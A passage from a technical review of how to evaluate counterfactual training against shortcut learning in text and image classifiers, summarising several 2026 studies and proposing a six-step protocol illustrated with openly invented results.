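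The most direct evidence for the second claim comes from changing the shortcut and checking whether the model's predictions change. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this test for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation", and writes each as a short program that returns true or false. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label in two separate samples. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly, the classifier was using the pattern.

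On MNLI, BERT used nine of the ten patterns found and RoBERTa used six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, yet neither model relied on it. As with partial-input baselines, finding a pattern in the data does not show that a model uses it.

In a hand check, 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed, and that removing several patterns together overstates the effect of each. They also found that BERT used none of the 13 patterns tested in sentiment data, a result they consider correct because the task is about sentiment words. But an edit that must keep a review positive will often replace one positive word with another. If the prediction doesn't change, the model doesn't depend on that particular word, but it may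 still depend on positive words in general.

The best method of using the confirmed patterns to rebalance training raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test of word overlap, from 52.4 to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 74.5 to 78.6%. The evaluation is not circular, because other researchers built HANS, but it does test a shortcut that the training targeted. BERT's result also varied considerably across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

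Circularity can return when the same method generates the images for training and testing. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers on data in which the angle of an X-ray predicted the diagnosis. Under the strongest bias, changing the angle with an image generator flipped 59.3% of predictions, but only 11.5% after training on such images. Duplicating the rare combinations of angle and diagnosis, a sensible control, did not keep reliance on the angle this low across all levels of bias. But the study used the same method to generate both sets of images, so the classifier may have learned partly to ignore marks the generator leaves.

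Fully establishing the second claim would not establish the third. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and average its predictions over edited versions of each input in which the shortcut takes different values. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the cue and 0.4 without it. Equal weights give an average of 0.65 whether or not the original input contains the cue, and weights of 0.2 on the first prediction and 0.8 on the second give 0.50. Neither average depends on the cue, but they can't both be the best prediction. Matton and colleagues prove that the best weights depend on the training distribution, and that in general the trained model and unlabelled test data are not enough to find them.

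### A protocol

These results suggest six requirements for an evaluation of counterfactual training:

1. Train a control with the same number of extra examples, all ordinary. Any gain should be measured against this control, not against the original model.
2. Train a second control whose extra examples are ordinary but have the same targets in the same proportions. If the edited examples all have a no-answer label, so should these.
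3. Keep at least one kind of edit out of training. It should come from people or a different program, and its target should be a new answer, because a model can't pass by refusing.
4. Score answerable and unanswerable questions separately, using the same trained model and data with the original answer frequencies.
5. Choose a second shortcut in advance, leave it untreated, and measure reliance on it before and after.
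6. Repeat every run with at least five seeds and choose all settings on validation data. If the new method were only as good as the control, all five of its runs would beat all five of the control's only once in 252 comparisons.

The invented results below apply the protocol to a model that generates free-form answers and tends to answer from the question alone. Every row after the first adds 10,000 examples. The held-out edit replaces the answer in the passage. The untreated shortcut is picking an answer close to the question's words, measured as the accuracy gap between near and distant answers. Figures are averages over five seeds, with the range in brackets for the other dataset.

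| Added training data | Random passage declined (%) | Replaced answer given (%) | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, other dataset | Untreated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 60 (59–61) | 9 |
| Ordinary examples | 73 | 62 | 82 | 72 | 62 (61–63) | 9 |
| Ordinary unanswerable questions | 84 | 60 | 77 | 79 | 60 (59–61) | 9 |
| Random passages | 99 | 61 | 78 | 78 | 60 (59–61) | 9 |
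| Random passages, triple weight | 100 | 48 | 61 | 91 | 51 (49–53) | 8 |
| Passages without the evidence | 95 | 74 | 81 | 79 | 64 (57–69) | 9 |
| Questions with a swapped entity | 96 | 75 | 81 | 79 | 66 (65–67) | 16 |
| All three kinds of edit | 98 | 80 | 82 | 79 | 67 (66–68) | 9 |

The rows permit these verdicts:

- None: the model often answers from the question alone, since it gives the replaced answer only 60% of the time.
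- Ordinary examples: more data helps a little everywhere. A claim of better generalisation has to beat 62, not 60.
- Ordinary unanswerable questions: a higher share of no-answer labels is enough to make the model decline more random passages and to shift F1 from answerable to unanswerable questions. It doesn't make the model read the passage.
- Random passages: only the first claim holds. The model passes the test it trained on, but it gives the replaced answer no more often than the controls do, and its other scores match those of the model trained on unanswerable questions.
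- Random passages, triple weight: the model has learned to refuse. An average of the two F1 scores would be 76, slightly above the original 75, and would hide the loss of 19 points on answerable questions.
- Passages without the evidence: the model relies less on the question alone, which supports the second claim. The third remains open, because its runs on the other dataset range from well below the control to well above it.
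- Questions with a swapped entity: the second and third claims hold, but the model now relies more on word distance. It could do worse than before on data where the answer is far from the question's words.
- All three kinds of edit: the evidence supports less reliance on the targeted shortcut and better generalisation, with no sign of a switch to word distance. It doesn't establish the fourth claim, since the model could be using a shortcut nobody measured, and it still fails to give the replaced answer one time in five.
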